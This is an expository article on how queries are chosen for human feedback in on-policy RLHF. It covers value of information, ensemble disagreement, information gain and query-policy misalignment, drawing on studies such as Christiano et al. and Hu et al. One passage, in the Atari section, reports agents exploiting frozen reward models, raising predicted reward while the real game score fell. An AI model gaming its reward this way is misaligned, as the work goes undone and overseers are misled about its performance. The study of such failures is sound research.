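# Selecting high-impact states for on-policy reinforcement learning from human feedback, and why this remains an open problem

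## Why the choice of what people judge steers what an agent learns

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position in a maze, a frame of a video game, or the text of a conversation so far. It takes an action and ends up in a new state. The rule that picks an action in each state is the agent's policy, now usually a neural network. In ordinary RL, the environment also returns a number, the reward, after every action. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average return, which is the total reward over a run.

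For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a formula for the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple formula based on the robot's sensor readings will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the formula with people's judgments. People compare samples of the agent's behaviour and say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences and supplies the reward. By 2023, RLHF had become the main technique for fine-tuning large language models such as GPT-4 and Claude (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

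An agent produces far more behaviour than people can look at. In the 2017 experiments, raters gave feedback on less than 1% of it. Some rule, even a random draw, therefore has to pick which states and actions people judge. The rule matters more here than in most of machine learning because the judgments change the policy, and the policy determines what there is to judge next. Ideally the rule would pick high-impact states, where a human judgment would most improve the final policy. Nobody has a general way to do this for an agent that learns only from its own current behaviour.

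### The feedback loop

Training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories, which are complete runs.
2. A selection rule picks pairs of segments, short sequences of states and actions cut from those runs, and a person says which segment of each pair is better. One such request is a query, and the answer is a label.
3. The reward model adjusts to fit all the labels so far.
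4. An RL algorithm updates the policy to collect more of the reward that the model now predicts.

Christiano and colleagues ran these steps in parallel. Their segments were video clips of one to two seconds, and contractors typically answered in three to five seconds, so an experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time. With 700 human labels, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as those trained by ordinary RL on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 labels, and the results were more mixed. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward formula, using 900 queries in under an hour.

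Clip length was a compromise, because raters needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, while longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame.

To turn "this one is better" into a reward, most systems use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers segment A to segment B:

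P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Here R(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps of segment A. If the two segments have equal sums, the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is 50%. It is 73% if A's sum is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, since people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the difference is obvious.

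The formula depends only on the difference between the two segments' summed rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every state therefore leaves every prediction for equally long segments unchanged, so a label gives information about one segment only relative to the other. Because people in this set-up compare whole segments rather than single states, the network has to infer which steps led to the preference. "Judging a state" is shorthand for judging a segment that passes through it.

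### On-policy learning and on-policy queries

An RL algorithm is on-policy if it updates the policy only from behaviour the current policy has just produced. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes A2C, TRPO and PPO as on-policy. All three are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network's weights directly in the direction that raises the expected return. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can also learn from old runs or human demonstrations. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that on-policy training is usually more stable, while off-policy training gets more out of each sample because it keeps past behaviour in a buffer for reuse. Christiano and colleagues used A2C for the games and TRPO for the robots because the reward keeps changing while the reward model learns, and policy-gradient methods had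 worked with changing rewards before.

An on-policy query is about behaviour that the current policy is likely to produce, whatever algorithm does the learning. On-policy queries and on-policy learning can each occur without the other. An off-policy learner with a large buffer of old runs can still send only the newest ones to the rater. The usual method for language models combines on-policy learning with queries that quickly stop being on-policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how people compare responses from the model as it was before RL, and PPO then trains the model against a reward model trained only on those comparisons.

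On-policy queries focus human feedback on states the current policy visits. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that improving reward estimates for states it may never visit is wasted effort, and experiments have found gains from asking about recent behaviour. This reasoning is sound for the current policy, but training is supposed to change the policy, and the state that would change it most may be one it seldom visits.

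### What an answer is worth

The standard way to put a number on a query is its value of information, the expected gain in return from learning the answer before acting:

value of a query = (average, over the possible answers, of the best expected return once the answer is in) − (best expected return without it)

A small example shows how this measure differs from two more obvious ones. An agent stands at a fork. The left corridor has a reward of 1, which is known from earlier labels. The right corridor has a reward of 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. A far room has a reward of −5 or 0.5 with equal probability. These probabilities represent uncertainty about fixed rewards, which a human judgment would reveal. The current policy goes left in 99% of runs and right in 1%, and it never enters the far room.

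| Place | Possible reward | Expected reward | Standard deviation | Share of runs | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left corridor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 99% | 0 |
| Right corridor | 3 (20%) or 0 (80%) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1% | 0.4 |
| Far room | −5 or 0.5 (50% each) | −2.25 | 2.75 | 0% | 0 |

Without further labels, the best plan is to go left and collect 1. If someone judges the right corridor, four times out of five the answer is 0 and the plan stays the same. One time out of five the answer is 3, and the agent switches and gains 2. The query is therefore worth 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4. Neither possible answer about the far room beats 1, so asking about it can't change the plan and is worth nothing, even though that room is by far the most uncertain place on the map. Asking about the left corridor is also worth nothing, even though the agent spends nearly all its time there.

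The figure of 0.4 assumes a rater who is never wrong. Suppose instead that the rater compares left with right and answers as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. The rater then prefers the right corridor 88% of the time if its reward is 3, and 27% of the time if its reward is 0. A vote for the right corridor raises the probability that its reward is 3 from 20% to about 45%. Its expected reward rises to 1.35, which is enough to justify switching, but the value of the query falls to about 0.14.

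*Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes active learning, the study of which data points to label, from optimisation. In active learning, the goal is to learn a whole function from few queries, whereas optimisation means finding the point where the function is highest. Someone who wanted to know all the rewards accurately should start with the far room, but an agent needs to know only where to go. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly note that the reward model is trained to predict comparisons but then used to train a policy, and that this mismatch can lead to worse policies.

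Christiano and colleagues considered the expected value of information the ideal criterion for choosing queries, but left it to future work. They instead used ensemble disagreement, the spread of predictions among several reward models trained on the same labels, which they called a crude approximation. The ideal criterion is hard to compute because it requires knowing the best expected return after each possible answer. This is easy to work out at a fork with three options, but for a neural network it would take a fresh training run for each possible answer to each candidate query. The values of separate queries also don't simply add up, since two answers can be useless alone but decisive together. Planning a whole sequence of queries is, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, itself a sequential decision problem over an enormous set of options.

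Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, came close to computing the quantity directly by using small tasks. They define the utility of labelling a state as the return of the policy learned with that label minus the return of the policy learned without it. This differs usefully from the textbook value of information because it reflects what a particular learning algorithm does with the label instead of what a perfect planner would do. Even in a small task, choosing 25 of 50 states to label allows about 10¹⁴ possible selections. Repeatedly adding the state with the highest utility came close to the best selection with far less computation, but it relied on an evaluator that gave the true return of every trial policy.

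They also tested rules that need no evaluator. Choosing states by how often the agent visits them worked poorly in some tasks and well in others. In a task with two rooms, where the best possible return is 1, labelling 30% of the states in proportion to visits gave a return of 0.1, against 0.5 for picking states at random. Every good run must cross the passage between the rooms, but few runs do, so sampling by visits rarely selects the states there. In a cliff-walking task, sampling from the visits of the newly updated policy did better than random picks, with a return of −93 against −1,275 for the same share of labels.

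### Why learning from current behaviour makes selection hard

Chaudhari and colleagues deliberately used a fixed set of recorded behaviour so that any state in it could be labelled, whether or not a policy could reach it. In on-policy learning, people can judge only what the agent has done. Christiano and colleagues could not place their agents in arbitrary states, because in tasks of that size the agent could never reach most random states. In the corridor example, only about 2% of randomly drawn pairs contain one left run and one right run, so the first informative comparison takes about 50 queries on average. With a budget of 20 comparisons, the chance of getting at least one is roughly a third. The far room never appears in any comparison. This does no harm here, but if the room might have held a reward of 10, a query about it would have been valuable but impossible to ask.

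The problem is worse in long tasks. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) describes a chain of states with a goal at the far end, where the chance of reaching the goal by random moves shrinks exponentially with the chain's length. If an agent must pick the right one of two actions 20 times in a row, random choices succeed about once in a million runs. Passive exploration means collecting feedback on whatever the current policy produces, without pushing it towards unfamiliar behaviour. On such a chain, it yields no labels near the goal. Directing the agent to states for the sake of labels creates a dilemma, which Kaufmann and colleagues describe as whether to visit states that may be bad but would provide useful information for the reward model, or states that currently look good.

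Suppose the label does arrive, and the reward model now correctly puts the right corridor at 3. The policy still has to change, and a policy-gradient method learns only from states it visits. The policy gradient theorem, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, gives the direction of the update:

∇J ∝ Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ Q(s, a) ∇π(a | s)

J is the expected return, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. The last term is the change in the weights that makes action a more likely. The visitation distribution μ(s) is the share of time the current policy spends in state s. It multiplies everything else, so a state with μ(s) near zero contributes almost nothing, however well people have judged it.

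The same damping applies to actions within a state. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a simple kind of policy, the upward push on an output equals its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. If the agent goes right 1% of the time, the average reward is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02, and the push towards the right corridor is 0.01 × (3 − 1.02), or about 0.02. If the agent went each way half the time, the push would be 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5, about 25 times stronger. Both calculations use exact gradients. In practice, the algorithm estimates the gradient from a sample of runs, and a batch with no right turn gives no push in that direction.

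Shang and colleagues conclude that if the reward model is wrong only about outputs that are very improbable at the start, the policy ends up close to where the correct rewards would have taken it. This guarantee weakens exponentially with training time, so it is of little use for long runs. In the short run, though, it implies that a label fixing such an error does little good. They also conclude that a mediocre output that is likelier than the best one can gain probability and stall training for an arbitrarily long time, as in the left corridor. Giving the mediocre output a wrongly low reward can then speed up learning. A label that makes the reward model more accurate can therefore slow learning down, at least in this setting, with one prompt, exact gradients and a policy much simpler than a language model. A real reward model also generalises from one label to similar behaviour, so a label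 on a rare output may shift the rewards of common ones.

Labels can also become less useful as training changes the policy. Ackermann and colleagues analyse what happens when people judge only the starting policy's responses. No reward model of limited size can match human preferences everywhere, so the fitting procedure finds the one that errs least on the responses in the dataset. Similarly, the straight line that best fits one stretch of a curve may fit poorly further along. As RL moves the policy away from where it started, the best reward model for the old responses is generally no longer the best one for the new responses. Ackermann and colleagues show that this gap remains even with unlimited labels on the old responses.

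Christiano and colleagues saw this effect in the Atari game Pong. When they collected all the labels at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

One remedy is to ask people about the new behaviour, but that takes time and money. Ackermann and colleagues instead reweight the old labels. Each comparison gets a weight equal to how likely the current policy is to produce that pair of responses, divided by how likely the old policy was. They then refit the reward model, continue RL for a while, and repeat. This beat standard RLHF on a summarisation task and a chatbot task without new labels. But if the policy in the corridor now goes each way half the time, an old left-right comparison gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.01), or about 25, so a few old labels,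 including any mistaken ones, would dominate the fit. If the old dataset contains no such comparison, reweighting cannot supply one.

The last difficulty is that some errors in the reward model reduce the chance of collecting the feedback that would correct them. If the model estimates the left corridor's value at 2 when the truth is 1, the agent keeps going left, people keep judging the left corridor, and the estimate comes down. But if the model estimates the right corridor's value at 0 when the truth is 3, each update makes right turns rarer. Once they have fallen from 1% of runs to 0.1%, the average wait for an informative comparison has grown from 50 queries to 500, and the estimate stays at 0 because people so rarely get to judge the right corridor.

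Psychologists call this pattern in people the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that the effect occurs even when the learner only samples an option less after a bad impression, rather than avoiding it altogether. Statisticians have seen the same pattern in clinical trials and other studies where early results decide what to sample next. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) traces the bias to the way early luck affects later sampling. An option with a lucky start gets more samples, which bring its estimate back toward its true average, while an option with an unlucky start gets few, so its estimate stays too low.

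The bias can also run upwards. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that the downward result holds for a fixed option at a fixed time. If the results also influence when to stop or which option to report, the net bias can be upwards. Both happen in training, where someone decides when to stop and keeps the policy that looks best. These theorems concern plain averages, not neural networks, but they suggest that the behaviour training settles on may be overestimated and the discarded alternatives underestimated.

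Some common precautions reduce the problem. Christiano and colleagues began with comparisons of segments from an untrained policy. For the Atari games, they trained the reward model on these comparisons before RL started, so that the agent would be less likely to irreversibly learn a bad policy from an untrained reward model. They also adjusted a bonus for varied behaviour in TRPO, which can otherwise explore too little when the reward function changes. Language-model training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. This slows the loss of discarded behaviour, but it also limits the changes that training is meant to produce.

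### The problem as researchers described it in 2023

Casper and colleagues' 2023 survey groups several of these difficulties under the problem of training the reward model and the policy jointly. The reward model shapes the policy, and the policy produces the reward model's training data. If people judge only a fixed, old dataset, the reward model is likely to generalise badly. If they judge fresh samples from the policy, the system becomes prone to "auto-induced distributional shift". *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) introduced this term for changes in a learner's data caused by its own predictions or behaviour, such as when a content recommendation system changes which users it has. In RLHF, Casper and colleagues wrote, features with overestimated rewards gradually become more common in the feedback data, and features with underestimated rewards disappear.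 Errors can accumulate, and feedback can hardly correct them once the policy has stopped producing varied alternatives.

The survey treated the timing of labels as a separate problem. Teams that train language models mostly run the steps of the loop one after another and collect new labels after a certain number of rounds of policy training. If they collect too often, they waste information in the labels they already have. If they wait too long, the policy moves into regions where the reward model is unreliable, which is hard to detect without labels from those regions. The survey gave no rule for choosing the interval, but noted that it might help to measure how far the policy's outputs have moved from the original model's and how much an ensemble of reward models disagrees.

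In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used a fixed schedule that halved the labelling rate each time the length of training doubled. Human contractors followed it only roughly. On the Atari games, human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. One explanation the team considered was that contractors worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated labels in narrow parts of the state space. The timing of people's work can therefore also affect which states get labelled.

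Casper and colleagues suggested, as a rough target, labeling examples distributed like those the system will encounter in use, with extra weight on examples that are hard for the reward model. They thought it helpful to label examples on which the reward model is uncertain, but warned that the available measures of a deep network's confidence are heuristics and can be unreliable. They listed as open problems how to define the diversity of data, how diversity relates to data efficiency, and how to select diverse data effectively. They rated the shift in the data and the timing of labels as "tractable", meaning that better methods within RLHF could plausibly deal with them, but called the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback "fundamental".

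That was the view in 2023, and parts of it are now dated. Reweighting like that proposed by Ackermann and colleagues is one of the improvements within RLHF that the survey had hoped for. There has been less progress on the selection problem. Kaufmann and colleagues compared the published rules for choosing queries and found that uncertainty-based rules often beat random choice, though random choice sometimes did surprisingly well. They concluded that which rule suits which situation is still an open question. In 2026 Gong, Yao and colleagues, in *Influence-based Online Experience Selection for Effective RLHF*, called the related question of how to select the most useful experiences for a language model's RL training "an open problem". Chaudhari and colleagues measured the effect of a label on the learned policy more directly than most, but they did so for learners that estimate the value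 of actions from recorded data and left policy-gradient methods to future work.

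## Asking where reward models disagree

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used ensemble disagreement in place of the value of information to choose queries. If several reward models trained on the same labels predict different answers to a question, the labels haven't settled it, so a person's answer should be informative. The team trained three reward models, each on a random sample drawn with replacement from the collected comparisons. They sampled ten candidate pairs of segments for every pair the rater would compare. All three models predicted which segment of each pair the rater would prefer, and the team sent the rater the pairs with the highest variance among the predictions.

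They tried this with on-policy learners on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. They also ran ablations, changing or removing one part of the method at a time to see which parts mattered. In these runs, a program replaced the rater and always preferred the segment with the higher true reward. Most robotics results are averages of five runs with 700 of these synthetic labels each, and most Atari results are averages of three runs with 5,500 each.

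In one ablation, which chose queries at random instead of by disagreement, the agent did better in some tasks. Another ablation collected all the labels at the start of training and did badly, producing the endless Pong rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to give feedback throughout training, and their evidence for this was stronger than their evidence for asking where the models disagree.

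### Later tests on Atari games and a walking robot

A year later, several of the same researchers dropped the rule. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games with up to 6,800 labels each and chose the clips at random. They reported that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates had not improved on random choice and had slowed the reward model's updates. They gave no scores for the comparison, so the size of any difference is unknown. They used a form of Q-learning, which is off-policy, but after the first batch they drew clips from the latest round of training, so the queries were close to on-policy.

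In these games, the choice among available clips mattered less than what the clips showed. Agents made no progress from preferences alone in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where random moves rarely lead anywhere, so it hardly mattered which of their clips a person judged. Ibarz and colleagues then trained the agents to imitate recorded human play first, and added automatic labels that marked clips of human play as better than clips of the agent's early play. Measured relative to the best score achieved on each game, agents with both aids and 3,400 labels did better on the worst of the nine games than agents with 6,800 labels and no human play did on the median game.

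The team also took finished reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch, with no further labels. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the original ones. They found ways to raise the predicted reward while the game score fell. The labels used to train these reward models came from a different agent's full training run. This persistent exploitation appeared only when labeling had stopped, which is a good reason to keep collecting labels on the current agent's behavior.

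Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, reached a more favourable result for uncertainty. They compared six selection rules on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot that learns to walk, with ten runs per rule and budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries:

- random choice;
- disagreement among three reward models;
- the entropy of a single model's prediction, which is highest when the model gives each segment a 50% chance;
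- coverage, which picks pairs that differ as much as possible from one another;
- disagreement followed by coverage;
- entropy followed by coverage.

Disagreement and entropy both led to higher returns than the other rules. Coverage did no better than random choice and took longer to compute.

This is evidence for asking where a reward model is uncertain, but it comes from one task with simulated answers. The learner was also off-policy. It used PEBBLE, which first explores widely without any reward and then keeps its experience for reuse. The selection rules could therefore choose from a large and varied store of old and new behaviour, whereas an on-policy learner has only its latest runs. Lee and colleagues also tested a version built on the on-policy algorithm PPO, but every run used disagreement, so we can't tell from its scores whether the rule helps an on-policy learner.

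They also varied the timing of the queries, but in most tasks, asking more questions early or late in training made little difference compared with a constant rate. Wrong answers had a larger harmful effect, and both learners often performed poorly when the simulated teacher flipped one answer in ten. This is a concern for any rule that seeks out difficult questions.

### What a spread of predictions can mean

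Disagreement within an ensemble is a rough measure of uncertainty. Three networks with the same design and mostly the same labels may all extrapolate in the same way to behaviour that nobody has judged. If all three wrongly predict a reward of 0 for the right corridor, they agree, so the rule gives no reason to ask about it. Three models are also a small sample. If each model only predicts which segment the rater will prefer, the votes can split only 3–0 or 2–1, so the rule can sort thousands of candidates into only two groups. Using the predicted probabilities gives a finer ranking, but each variance still comes from three numbers, so many pairs will be in the top tenth by chance.

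The other weakness of an entropy rule is that it treats two kinds of uncertainty alike. A prediction near 50% may mean that the reward model hasn't learned enough to tell which segment is better, which is epistemic uncertainty that more data would remove. It may also mean that the two segments are about equally good, so people would split on them however many answers were collected. Disagreement between reward models does better, at least when measured on their predicted probabilities, because models that have all learned that a pair is evenly matched will all predict 50% and so won't disagree.

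A measure called information gain separates the two kinds of uncertainty explicitly:

information gain = (entropy of the models' average prediction) − (average entropy of each model's own prediction)

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer, in bits. The second is the part that would remain even if we knew which model was right. The table applies the formula to four invented pairs of segments. For each pair, two equally credible reward models predict the chance that the rater prefers the first segment.

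| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Entropy of average | Standard deviation | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5% | 95% | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| C | 30% | 70% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| D | 70% | 99% | 0.62 | 0.145 | 0.14 |

Entropy can't distinguish A, where an answer would give no evidence about which model is right, from B, where it would nearly settle the question. Disagreement correctly ranks B first and A last, but it ranks C above D, whereas information gain ranks D above C. In C, both models predict a noisy answer, so neither answer would be strong evidence against either model. In D, a vote for the second segment is 30 times as likely under model 1 as under model 2.

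Information gain still measures how much an answer reveals about the reward, not how much it improves the policy. In the corridor example, a reliable judgment of the far room provides one bit, because its two possible rewards are equally likely, while a judgment of the right corridor provides 0.72 bits. A rule based on information gain would therefore choose the far room for the rater to judge, even though the answer wouldn't improve the policy.

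In the B-Pref experiments, one simulated teacher answered "equal" whenever two segments had nearly the same true reward. Uncertainty-based rules for selecting queries drew more of these ties than the other rules did, but their agents still earned higher returns. Lee and colleagues suggest that highly uncertain queries are informative for the reward model despite the ties. A reliable "equal" label trains the model to predict the same total reward for both segments. By contrast, a rater who has to pick a winner between such segments chooses almost at random, so the harm from near-ties depends partly on whether raters may decline to choose. Christiano and colleagues let raters answer "tie" or "can't tell", and discarded the "can't tell" answers.

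A further explanation for disappointing results, query-policy misalignment, is that the most disputed pairs often show behaviour the current policy has left behind.

### Better estimates and a different target

Researchers have since worked on both the uncertainty estimate and the rule that uses it, including with small add-on networks that estimate uncertainty for language models. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, replaced the ensemble with a running estimate of which reward models fit the answers so far. Their method, PreferenceEKF, works as follows:

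1. It trains one network on eight labelled comparisons and records how the network's weights move during training.
2. It keeps the 200 main directions of this movement and from then on changes the weights only along them. This makes it feasible to track a bell-shaped probability distribution over possible weights.
3. It draws 100 reward models from the distribution and picks the query with the highest information gain.
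4. After the answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard engineering tool for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements, updates the distribution. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.

An ensemble requires training each member separately, whereas this method can draw any number of models. In the tests, it ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five.

The tests covered 12 sets of recorded behaviour, from walking robots, a robotic hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. In each, the method chose 60 queries from a pool of 150,000 pairs. The labels were synthetic, with roughly 5–15% of them wrong. Zhou and Biyik scored each method by how well its reward model predicted held-out answers over the course of learning. They ran every method with random queries as well, which gives an unusually direct test of selection:

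| Method | Gain from information-gain queries over random queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The Laplace approximation, last-layer sampling and dropout also produce a range of plausible models from one network. Choosing queries helped the ensemble most. It barely helped PreferenceEKF, and the small gain could be chance. Yet with chosen queries for both, PreferenceEKF beat the ensemble by 0.05, which implies that PreferenceEKF with random queries was still about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen ones. In this test, learning more from each answer helped more than asking better questions. When disagreement or entropy replaced information gain as the selection rule, chosen queries no longer beat random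 ones for either PreferenceEKF or last-layer sampling, the two strongest methods.

Zhou and Biyik then used the learned reward models to train policies on the recorded behaviour. The policies from all the active methods performed about equally well, at or slightly below the level of policies trained on the true reward, so the differences in prediction had little effect on the agent's return. Because the agents learned from recordings, the experiments left out the feedback loop between labels and behaviour. In a separate test with labels from crowdsourced human annotators, none of the methods predicted the answers well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences in what the annotators preferred.

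Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, kept a conventional uncertainty estimate and changed the target. Their goal is to identify the better response in every pair of a fixed pool. For this goal, the width of a confidence interval can mislead. Suppose the estimated reward difference for one pair is 3, with a margin of error of 2. The estimate is imprecise, but the first response is almost certainly better. For another pair the estimate is 0.2 with a margin of error of 0.5, so either response could be better. Their rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

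(margin of error) − |estimated difference|

This gives 2 − 3 = −1 for the first pair and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the second, so the second goes to the rater. A rule based on width alone would choose the first.

Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer labels than a width-only rule. They analyse a case with d unrelated pairs, where the true difference is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small number ε. A width-only rule spreads its labels almost evenly across the pairs and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. Their rule stops labelling the easy pairs and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

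Asking about the predictions nearest 50% without considering their margin of error is a common shortcut, but a mistake. Zhao and Jun tested it on 100 synthetic pairs, 40 of which were close calls and very similar to one another. The shortcut repeatedly selected these 40 and gathered little information about the rest. It did much worse than every other method in the test, including random choice.

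Zhao and Jun tested their rule on real preferences between chatbot responses, using a dataset published by Anthropic. Averaged over 50 runs, the rule produced more accurate reward models than random choice and four other rules. Its reward models were also better on average at picking the best of eight new responses to a prompt, as judged by two larger reward models, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. Zhao and Jun did not train a policy, and they say it is an open question how reward-model accuracy affects the final language model.

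Their target is also inefficient if the aim is a good policy. When the true reward difference is 0.1, a rater who answers as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts prefers the better response only 52.5% of the time. Identifying the better response with 95% confidence from that pair's labels alone would take about 1,500 labels. With a difference of 2, a handful is enough. The hardest pairs therefore take the most labels, even though choosing wrongly between two nearly equal responses lowers a policy's reward very little unless it faces the same choice many times.

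### Asking about single actions after each episode

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) measures uncertainty about which action is best, rather than uncertainty about the reward. The agent uses Q-learning and keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After each episode (one complete run), it estimates the probability that each action it took was the best one available in that state. This estimate combines earlier human feedback with the values in the table, which count as less certain the fewer times the agent has tried the action. The agent then asks trainers about the state-action pairs with the most uncertain estimates, and they answer "right" or "wrong". With four possible actions, uncertainty is highest at a probability of 25%, the same as a random guess.

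Simulated trainers gave the feedback, and four of them answered correctly 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The method estimated each trainer's reliability as it went along and weighted the answers accordingly. The tests used small grid games and a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the agent doses insulin to keep a virtual patient's blood glucose in a healthy range. In the table, the games' scores are areas under the learning curve, so faster learning scores higher. The glucose scores are the percentage of time in range during training.

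| Task | No feedback | Random queries | Uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 201.33 | 209.19 | 209.75 |
| Pac-Man | 546.91 | 632.02 | 660.77 |
| Frozen Lake, easy map | 0.24 | 38.30 | 38.59 |
| Frozen Lake, most constrained map | 0.00 | 19.12 | 26.40 |
| Glucose, child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Glucose, adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Glucose, adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

Most of the improvement came from having any feedback at all. Choosing the queries added another 5 to 8 percentage points in the glucose task and 38% on the most constrained Frozen Lake map, but almost nothing on Taxi or the easy map. Erskine and colleagues think the gain depends on how many good routes a task offers. On the constrained maps, every successful run must pass through certain gates, much like the passage between two rooms in the experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues. On an open map, several actions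 in a state may be equally good, so the agent stays uncertain which is best even though the answer makes no difference. This is the same near-tie problem that occurs with segments, but here the ties are between actions.

Of the rules tested against random choice here, this one comes closest to the value of information. An unknown reward leads to a query only if it leaves the best action in doubt, and every query is about something the agent has just done. But the rule ignores the stakes, so it ranks two equally uncertain choices equally even if a mistake loses 0.01 reward in one and 100 in the other.

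The setting is also easier than in most RLHF. The agent received the environment's own reward throughout, and human feedback only supplemented it. A table of values works for small grids and coarse glucose readings but not for video frames or text. Also, Q-learning is off-policy, so although the queries were on-policy, the results don't show how an on-policy learner such as PPO would respond to them.

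## Asking about what the agent does now

Choosing queries by uncertainty often works only slightly better than choosing them at random. In *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from teachers with conflicting preferences, picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than necessary improved performance only modestly. The amount of behaviour in each query mattered more than which segments it showed.

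Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. Selecting the most informative pair from an off-policy learner's old runs often turns up behaviour the agent has already given up. A person's answer about which behaviour they prefer then makes the reward model more accurate overall but hardly affects the next policy update. They call this query-policy misalignment and address it by asking only about recent behaviour.

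### A point crossing a square

In their first demonstration, a point moves around a square. It starts at (1, 1), has to reach (10, 10) as quickly as possible, and can move by at most 1 along each axis per step. The true reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal. A simulated rater uses this reward to compare five-step segments. The agent learns with PEBBLE, the off-policy method used in the B-Pref experiments, and gets eight queries, one at a time.

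Hu and colleagues always chose the first query at random, then compared three rules for choosing later ones: random choice from stored experience, the largest ensemble disagreement, and random choice from the newest runs. Under the first two rules, the queried segments typically lay outside the area the policy was visiting at the time. The agent learned much faster when the queries came from the newest runs. Its reward model penalized detours more strictly than the true reward did, which Hu and colleagues think made it a better guide to the goal.

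A test with eight queries in an empty square is weak evidence about robots, so the team repeated it on three simulated walking and running tasks. They computed how likely the current policy was to choose the actions in each segment sent to the rater. This likelihood was low for PEBBLE's usual queries. Restricting the queries to recent runs raised it substantially, and the agents' returns rose too. Because the team changed nothing else, this is the cleanest evidence for the explanation.

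### Recent queries and recent practice

The full method, query-policy alignment (QPA), makes three changes to PEBBLE:

1. It draws queries at random from a small buffer of the newest trajectories. The buffer holds 10 trajectories in most tasks and 30 or 60 in the robot-arm tasks, compared with 100 for PEBBLE.
2. It takes half of the experience for training the agent's value estimates from this small buffer and half from the whole store. The agent therefore practises more on the kind of behaviour that the rater has just judged.
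3. It cuts 20 pairs of shorter snippets from each labelled pair and gives them all the original label.

QPA also uses a single reward model where PEBBLE trains three, because random choice needs no measure of disagreement.

Hu and colleagues support the idea with an error bound. It concerns the gap between the true value of the current policy's actions and the agent's estimate of that value, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits:

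average value error ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here ε is the reward model's average error over the same visits, and α is the average error the agent adds when it estimates long-run values from the predicted rewards. The discount factor γ, which sets how much future rewards count, was 0.99 in the experiments, so an average reward error of 0.01 per step could produce a value error of up to 1. Errors in places the policy never visits don't appear in the bound, which is the argument for collecting labels on current behaviour.

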